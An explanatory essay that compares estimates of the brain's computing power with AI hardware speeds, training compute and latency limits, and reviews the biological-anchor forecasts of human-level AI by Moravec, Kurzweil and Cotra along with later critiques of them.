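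The first version held up to about 200,000 neurons on a silicon wafer and typically ran 10,000 times faster than biological neurons. The wafer had a little over 40 million synapses, so it had room for only about 40,000 neurons if each had a realistic 1,000 synapses. The newer chip, BrainScaleS-2, has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses, and runs about 1,000 times faster than biological neurons. Benjamin Cramer and colleagues reported in 2022 that it could classify up to 85,000 small images of handwritten digits a second.

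These circuits reproduce the main behaviour of a spiking neuron at a thousand or more times its natural speed, with every neuron working at once. That answers one objection to the 10,000-fold claim, but the electronic neurons are much simpler than real cells, and a brain has about 170 million times as many neurons as the newer chip.

Speeding up the neurons also shortens the time allowed for signals between them, which limits how large the machine can be. In a network running 1,000 times faster than the brain, a signal that takes a millisecond in the brain has to arrive within a microsecond. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 760 million BrainScaleS-2 chips. At 32 square millimetres each, they would cover a square about 156 metres wide. A signal in a cable would cross it in 0.8 microseconds, just within the limit. At 10,000 times the brain's speed, the limit would be a tenth of a microsecond,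 and a signal could not reach most of the machine in time. Nearby neurons could still meet the limit, and denser or stacked circuits would shorten the distances. The machine would also produce 1,000 or 10,000 times as many spikes per second as a brain, and the links between chips would have to carry them.

### What counts as thinking faster?

Suppose a language model needs 10,000 tokens of connected reasoning to solve a certain kind of problem, and writes 54 tokens per second. Three different changes could all be described as making it faster:

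| Change | Tokens per second in one text | Time for one problem | Problems solved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 185 seconds | 19 |
| Hardware that writes 750 tokens per second | 750 | 13 seconds | 270 |
| A hundred copies on separate hardware | 54 each | 185 seconds | About 1,900 |
| A better model that needs only 2,000 tokens | 54 | 37 seconds | 97 |

A hundred copies solve the most problems but don't solve any one of them sooner. The better model reaches an answer sooner, although it writes no faster. Erdil wanted discussions of "cognitive speed" to focus on throughput, because an AI workforce doing far more arithmetic than all human brains combined would be fast in an important sense. But throughput matters much less for a long argument in which each step depends on the last.

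Erdil also argued that speed means little without quality. A calculator answers faster than any language model, and GPT-3.5 wrote faster than the more capable GPT-4, but he didn't think it useful to call either the faster thinker. A commenter had pointed out that 50 tokens per second comes to about 18,000 lines of code an hour, at least 100 times what a programmer usually writes, but conceded that the models of early 2024 could write little beyond routine code.

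Since then, hardware has weakened the link between quality and speed. The fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol is the same model as the standard one, and Er reports no loss of quality in Cerebras's tests. Erdil's trade-off still applies when choosing among models on the same chip, where a larger model usually takes longer per token, but the speed of a model of a given quality also depends on the hardware.

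The essayist Gwern expects much more of this. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, he takes a programming task that a model finishes in 1.5 seconds at 1,500 tokens per second, and guesses that it could eventually take about 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold gain. This would require combining many changes, such as merging layers, shortening the written reasoning, building the model into the chip and running the chip hotter. Nobody has combined them all, and some could lower the model's quality. He also notes that a fast system can make up for some lack of intelligence by producing ten attempts and keeping the best or, in a contest such as high-speed trading, by reacting before its opponent.

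Even at equal quality, there may be no single ratio between the speeds of two thinkers. In the comments on his post, Erdil recalled that in 1997 Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, was about as strong as the world chess champion, while programs on ordinary computers would have needed vastly more time to play at that level. He took this as an example of a machine that could match people but only more slowly. Another commenter replied that people gained more from extra time than the programs did, because people searched only the promising lines of play. If so, a program could be faster than a person at finding a decent move but slower at finding an excellent one.

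Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, made a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares. He agreed with Erdil that dividing a clock speed by a firing rate was the wrong calculation, and he thought it was confused to compare existing language models with people, because they were doing different things. But he was fairly confident that AI would eventually think and act at least 10 to 100 times faster than a person, though he thought this might be decades away. For example, he expected an AI founding a company to read up on tax law, write job advertisements, compare offices and redesign its product 10 to 100 times faster than a good human founder, except when it had to wait for other people.

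Byrnes saw no real disagreement with Erdil, and they did agree on most points. Erdil also thought AI could become faster than people, and objected mainly to how others had reached that conclusion. But they differed about the cause, as Erdil expected any speed advantage to come from throughput and better software rather than lower latency. The Cerebras figures are evidence against his view, because hardware that cut the time per token produced a 14-fold gain on the same model.

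Nobody has settled how many sequential steps a machine needs to do a piece of thinking as well as a person. A model generating 750 tokens per second would finish an hour of human work ten times faster than a person if the work took 270,000 sequential tokens, and 10,000 times faster if it took 270.

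## What do these comparisons add to forecasts of human-level AI?

Forecasters combine estimates of the brain's computing power with a growth rate for computing. If a brain does 10^15 operations per second and the computing that a dollar buys doubles every year or two, a forecaster can calculate when a machine that powerful will cost $1,000. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, the forecaster also has to assume that the software will be ready by then and that someone can afford to train it. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecasts of this kind, and enough time has passed to check parts of all three.

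### Moravec's thousand-dollar computer

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, raised his estimate of the brain's computing power about tenfold each time he published a new one. He recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his 1974 estimate was about 10^12 operations per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he used 10^13 and expected human-level AI to arrive with a supercomputer of that speed by about 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but human-level AI did not arrive with it.

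Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated that matching the brain would take 10^14 instructions per second. He started from the retina, which by his account detects edges and movement at a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second. He then multiplied this figure by 100,000, because the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume.

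Scaling by volume is the weakest step. Moravec's own neuron counts give a ratio of only 1,000, which would have returned his estimate to 10^12. As a check, he noted that the chess computer Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the computing power he estimated for the whole brain, and he thought it plausible that the world champion could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have seemed just as plausible.

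The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of 100 of Moravec's estimate. He doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person, so he asked when the same power would cost $1,000. He extended past trends and arrived at the 2020s.

Moravec was right about peak arithmetic. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card launched at $999 in January 2025, peaks at over 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. But he thought a balanced computer also needed about one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second, a ratio that had held throughout the history of computing. The brain seemed to fit this ratio too, with 100 trillion synapses of one byte each. The card has 16 gigabytes, about 6,000 times less than the brain by that estimate, so the thousand-dollar machine he had in mind doesn't exist yet.

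### Kurzweil's two dates

Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations per second to get 2 × 10^16. According to Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Kurzweil said in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would reach this figure in 2023. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10^16 and expected $1,000 to buy it by about 2020. He expected the software to take until 2029 and thought it would come largely from scanning brains and working out how they function.

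The hardware is arriving later than Kurzweil predicted. Even on 4-bit numbers, its fastest format, the RTX 5080 peaks at about 9 × 10^14 operations per second, and Kurzweil's figures are 11 to 22 times higher. His date for the software is still three years away. So far, though, the most capable AI systems have come from training networks on huge amounts of text, with little contribution from brain scans.

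The same reasoning with a larger number can give the opposite forecast. Tim Dettmers combined his estimate of 10^21 FLOP/s with the limits he expected in high-performance computing, and concluded that runaway AI progress was unlikely this century.

Kurzweil also extended his curve far past the point where machines match people. By 2049, he said, a $1,000 computer would have ten billion times the power of a brain. Yudkowsky recalls asking him at a talk in about 2004 why the curve would keep its old pace once AIs could do thousands of years of chip research in a short time. Kurzweil answered that faster research was what would keep the trend going. He may be right, but a growth rate measured while people did all the research is weak evidence about the rate once AIs contribute.

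### Thirty years of learning

A machine with a brain's computing power would still have to learn what an adult knows. Carlsmith's central estimate covers only running a mind. Multiplying it by a billion seconds, or nearly 32 years, gives a rough figure for the computing a person does while growing up and gaining experience:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

AI developers passed this figure several years ago. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took on the order of 10^23 FLOP, less than one such lifetime. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes. The institute later estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers now publish few details, so estimates for newer models are scarce.

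These ratios are as uncertain as the brain estimate. With Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a 30-year life takes between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-4's training used the equivalent of anywhere from 2,000 lifetimes to a fifth of one. A language model is also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while a child needs far fewer words and also learns to see, walk and handle objects.

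In 1998, Moravec expected factories to train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times more powerful than the ones inside the robots, then copy the result into each robot. Because a trained model can be copied, unlike a person's education, it can be worthwhile for a developer to train a single model with as much computing as a brain does in many lifetimes.

A company can also do the work quickly. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 accelerators. If each sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, together they perform 10^24 FLOP in about 43 hours. A cluster can process millions of tokens at once, but a brain can have only one experience at a time, so a person can't fit 30 years of experience into two days.

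### Does evolution belong in the sum?

A baby is born with brain wiring that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, and some people think this counts as part of the brain's training. A commenter on an online forum used the idea to question what the brain's parallelism proves about AI. The commenter compared the brain to a finished model in use, and said that the process that produced it was very serial. Each generation descends from the survivors of the one before, so at one generation a year, 500 million years of animal evolution would be 500 million sequential steps.

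Another commenter objected that people learn throughout their lives on the same parallel hardware, and that the genome is too small to contain most of what an adult knows. Moravec also noted how small the genome is, with a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons. The first commenter replied that a short description can still take an enormous amount of computing to find. For example, a 20-character password is short, but guessing it by trial and error could take longer than the age of the universe.

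That reply is correct, but it matters for AI only if developers have to repeat evolution's search. They can skip part of it, because they design the networks themselves and train them on text written by people whose brains had already evolved. A total that includes evolution is therefore closer to an upper bound, for developers who have no better method than evolving minds by trial and error.

Cotra's 2020 report put the ceiling at about 10^41 FLOP, although a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives 10^45. Yudkowsky recalls an estimate of about 10^43 from around 2006. Even the lowest of these equals the computation done by a human brain over 10^17 lifetimes. Nearly all of Cotra's total comes from nematodes, because these tiny worms are so numerous.

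### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" were several guesses at the computation needed to train it. They included the computation in a human lifetime, in all of evolution, and in training a neural network with about a brain's computing power. She weighted the guesses and combined them.

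She estimated how many parameters the neural network would have, how many examples it would need and how much computing each example would take. Each example takes much more computing if the network has to learn from outcomes that are slow to appear. Feedback that takes a year instead of a second multiplies the computing by about 30 million.

Cotra then projected hardware prices, spending and improvements in algorithms. Alexander reported in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, that the result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

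His 2026 review finds that Cotra's largest error was in the growth rate. She expected effective computing, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. Newer data from Epoch AI put the factor at 10.7, which is roughly 3.6 from more computing multiplied by 3.0 from better algorithms. Cotra had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs, and said she had spent less time on this part than on any other. When the analyst John Crox put the newer rates into a later version of the model, its forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

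A simple calculation shows why the growth rate mattered more than the brain. Alexander describes the gap that Cotra's model has to cross as about 12 orders of magnitude. Here is how long that takes at a constant rate, and how far errors in the brain estimate move the date:

| Growth in effective computing | Time to grow by a factor of 10^12 | Shift from a tenfold error | Shift from a 10,000-fold error |
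|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times a year | 21.6 years | 1.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 10.7 times a year | 11.7 years | 1.0 year | 3.9 years |

Carlsmith's range spans a factor of 10,000. Under fast growth, moving from the bottom of that range to the top changes the date by less than four years, while the mistake about growth changes it by ten. If growth slowed to 40% a year, however, the brain estimate would again matter a great deal, because a tenfold error in it would change the date by nearly seven years.

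Alexander considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. This is a judgement about current expectations, since nothing that has happened so far contradicts Cotra's probabilities. Opinion is also less settled than he suggests. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the median expert on its panel expected human-level AI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its definition was demanding, covering nearly every kind of mainly non-physical work.

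### Update steps and the latency wall

All these forecasts assume that developers can turn more chips into more training. That works only while there is enough independent work to share among the chips. Training consists of update steps. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how to change every parameter to reduce the model's errors, and make the changes. The next step starts from the changed parameters, so the steps must run in sequence. Within a step, the layers also run in sequence, once forwards and once backwards.

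Developers have already shortened some of these chains. Liu and colleagues note that AI moved from recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time, to transformers. Larger batches also help, because a model then needs fewer steps to get through the same text, but their benefit runs out. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula from earlier work at OpenAI:

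Progress per step = greatest possible progress ÷ (1 + noise scale ÷ batch size)

The noise scale measures how much the calculated changes vary between examples. A batch with that number of examples achieves half the greatest possible progress per step. A batch ten times larger achieves 91%, so ten times the arithmetic less than doubles the progress.

*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports that during training, the useful batch size starts near zero, rises quickly and then levels off. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained a small model slightly better than before with 43% fewer steps. Longer training runs can also use larger batches. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) adopts a rule in which the useful batch size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. Under this rule, ten times as much text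 allows batches about three times as large but still requires 3.4 times as many sequential steps.

*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) points out that splitting the model itself among more chips also reduces efficiency, because the chips have to communicate and wait for one another. Suppose eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers. If they pass a single batch from one group to the next, seven groups are idle at any moment. Cutting the batch into 32 pieces reduces the idle share to 18%, but each group then has to fetch its parameters again for every piece. Newer schedules can eliminate nearly all the idle time.

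Delays between chips set a firmer limit. Erdil and his co-author David Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for the shortest possible multiplication plus the exchange of results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* works through an example with 120 layers, each of which needs two multiplications forwards and two backwards:

- Shortest step: 120 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 4.3 milliseconds.
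- Steps in three months: about 1.8 billion.
- Text processed, at 4 million tokens per step: about 7 × 10^15 tokens.

A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so this is enough text for a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10^31 FLOP. A larger run of this kind could not fit into three months, even with more chips. This limit, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph call a latency wall, is an application of Amdahl's law to training.

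Even at the wall, a three-month run can perform about 900 billion multiplications in sequence, while a brain taking 5 milliseconds per neuron step completes about 200 billion steps in 30 years.

Training runs become less efficient long before they reach the maximum feasible size. For H100 accelerators, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP would spend too much time moving data. Past that point, they estimated, ten times as many chips typically do only about five times as much work. A later study found that useful batch sizes grow faster than they had assumed, and Epoch AI reports that this raises the threshold to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. A still more optimistic rule for batch size, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, raises it to 3 × 10^33. The threshold therefore depends heavily on how batch size grows, which researchers have mostly measured on much smaller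 models.

Money and electricity may limit training runs before hardware efficiency does. At 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest data-centre campuses under discussion for 2030 could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. That range includes the original efficiency limit but lies below the revised one.

These calculations cover training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model has to finish its own attempt at a task before it can learn from the result. At 54 tokens per second, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes 31 minutes. If each update had to follow a new attempt, three months would allow about 4,300 updates. Developers can reduce the delay by letting attempts and updates overlap, or by using faster hardware. At 750 tokens per second, the same period would allow about 59,000 updates.

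These limits don't prevent a training run from matching the computation of a human lifetime, since 2 × 10^28 FLOP equals about 20,000 lifetimes. They do rule out repeating evolution in a three-month run, which would take 5 billion times more computation than the latency wall allows even if it needed only 10^41 FLOP.

### Yudkowsky and Karnofsky

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky argues that biological estimates of this kind are little help in predicting when AI will arrive. The date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing, but they have no graph of the other two.

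He compares computing power with energy. Nobody expects human-level AI to appear when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. He thinks counting operations is no better for forecasting, and seems better only because we know less about how brains use computation than about how they use energy.

The analogy goes a little too far. A watt can power any amount of computing, depending on the machine, but a correct count of the brain's operations gives the number used by at least one way of producing intelligence. The count doesn't show how many operations another method would need. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled designer could use fewer than the brain does, partly because fast hardware can run long chains of steps.

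Yudkowsky also tests against the past Cotra's assumption that better algorithms halve the computing needed every two to three years. If it held, a program using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with only 8 to 16 times as much computing as AlphaGo, the program that beat a leading professional in 2016. He finds this absurd, because in 2006 researchers had barely begun to train deep networks. A steady rate can't describe the invention of a new method, though it may describe how a known one improves.

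Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's model gave a soft upper bound on the date of transformative AI and did not assume that today's methods would be the ones to succeed. He argued that once developers can afford one expensive route to transformative AI, they will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. A better method would bring the date forward without invalidating the bound.

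The bound fails if the expensive route doesn't work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing design was a strong contender. They also disagreed about past forecasts. Yudkowsky cited a half-serious law that forecasts always put human-level AI 30 years away. Karnofsky answered that his own median was 40 years, and that some colleagues who used Cotra's analysis expected it within 15. He also defended Moravec's forecasts from the 1980s, which he thought looked impressive compared with the common view that AI was too distant to consider.

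Models have since improved far beyond GPT-3 without a wholly new approach, which supports Karnofsky. This isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's prediction, because developers also added reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Yudkowsky was right to distrust the assumption about algorithms, and progress has been faster than Cotra's model implied. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something else replaced it.

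### AI in late 2026

If computing power were all that mattered and Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 operations per second were right, human-level AI should have arrived by now. NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a single accelerator has exceeded that estimate at low precision for about four years.

AI systems have become much more capable over that time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of a set of software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers its tests unreliable for longer tasks. In September OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" able to carry out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

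The same systems still need a lot of human help. People set the research priorities for OpenAI's system, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the scientists who posed the questions rejected both results. Tests like these also don't cover the physical skills that Moravec wanted for his robots.

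Chips reached 10^15 FLOP/s before machines matched people, but this doesn't show that the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s. The machines could instead have lacked memory, training or a better algorithm. Failure with a given amount of computing proves only that the programs people have tried so far are not good enough.

The successes don't show that the brain does less computing, either. A language model does about two operations per token for each parameter it uses. A model that uses 5 billion parameters and writes 50 tokens per second needs about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a two-thousandth of Carlsmith's central figure. With 100 billion parameters in use, it would need about 10^13 FLOP/s, or 1% of that figure. Such a model can write better code than most people, but its computing needs are no more an estimate of the brain's than those of a pocket calculator, which beats most people at long division.

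A machine that could do everything a person can would be much better evidence, because its measured FLOP/s would be known to be enough to match human abilities. Carlsmith set out to estimate such an amount. The brain itself might still do a thousand times more or less computation than the machine.
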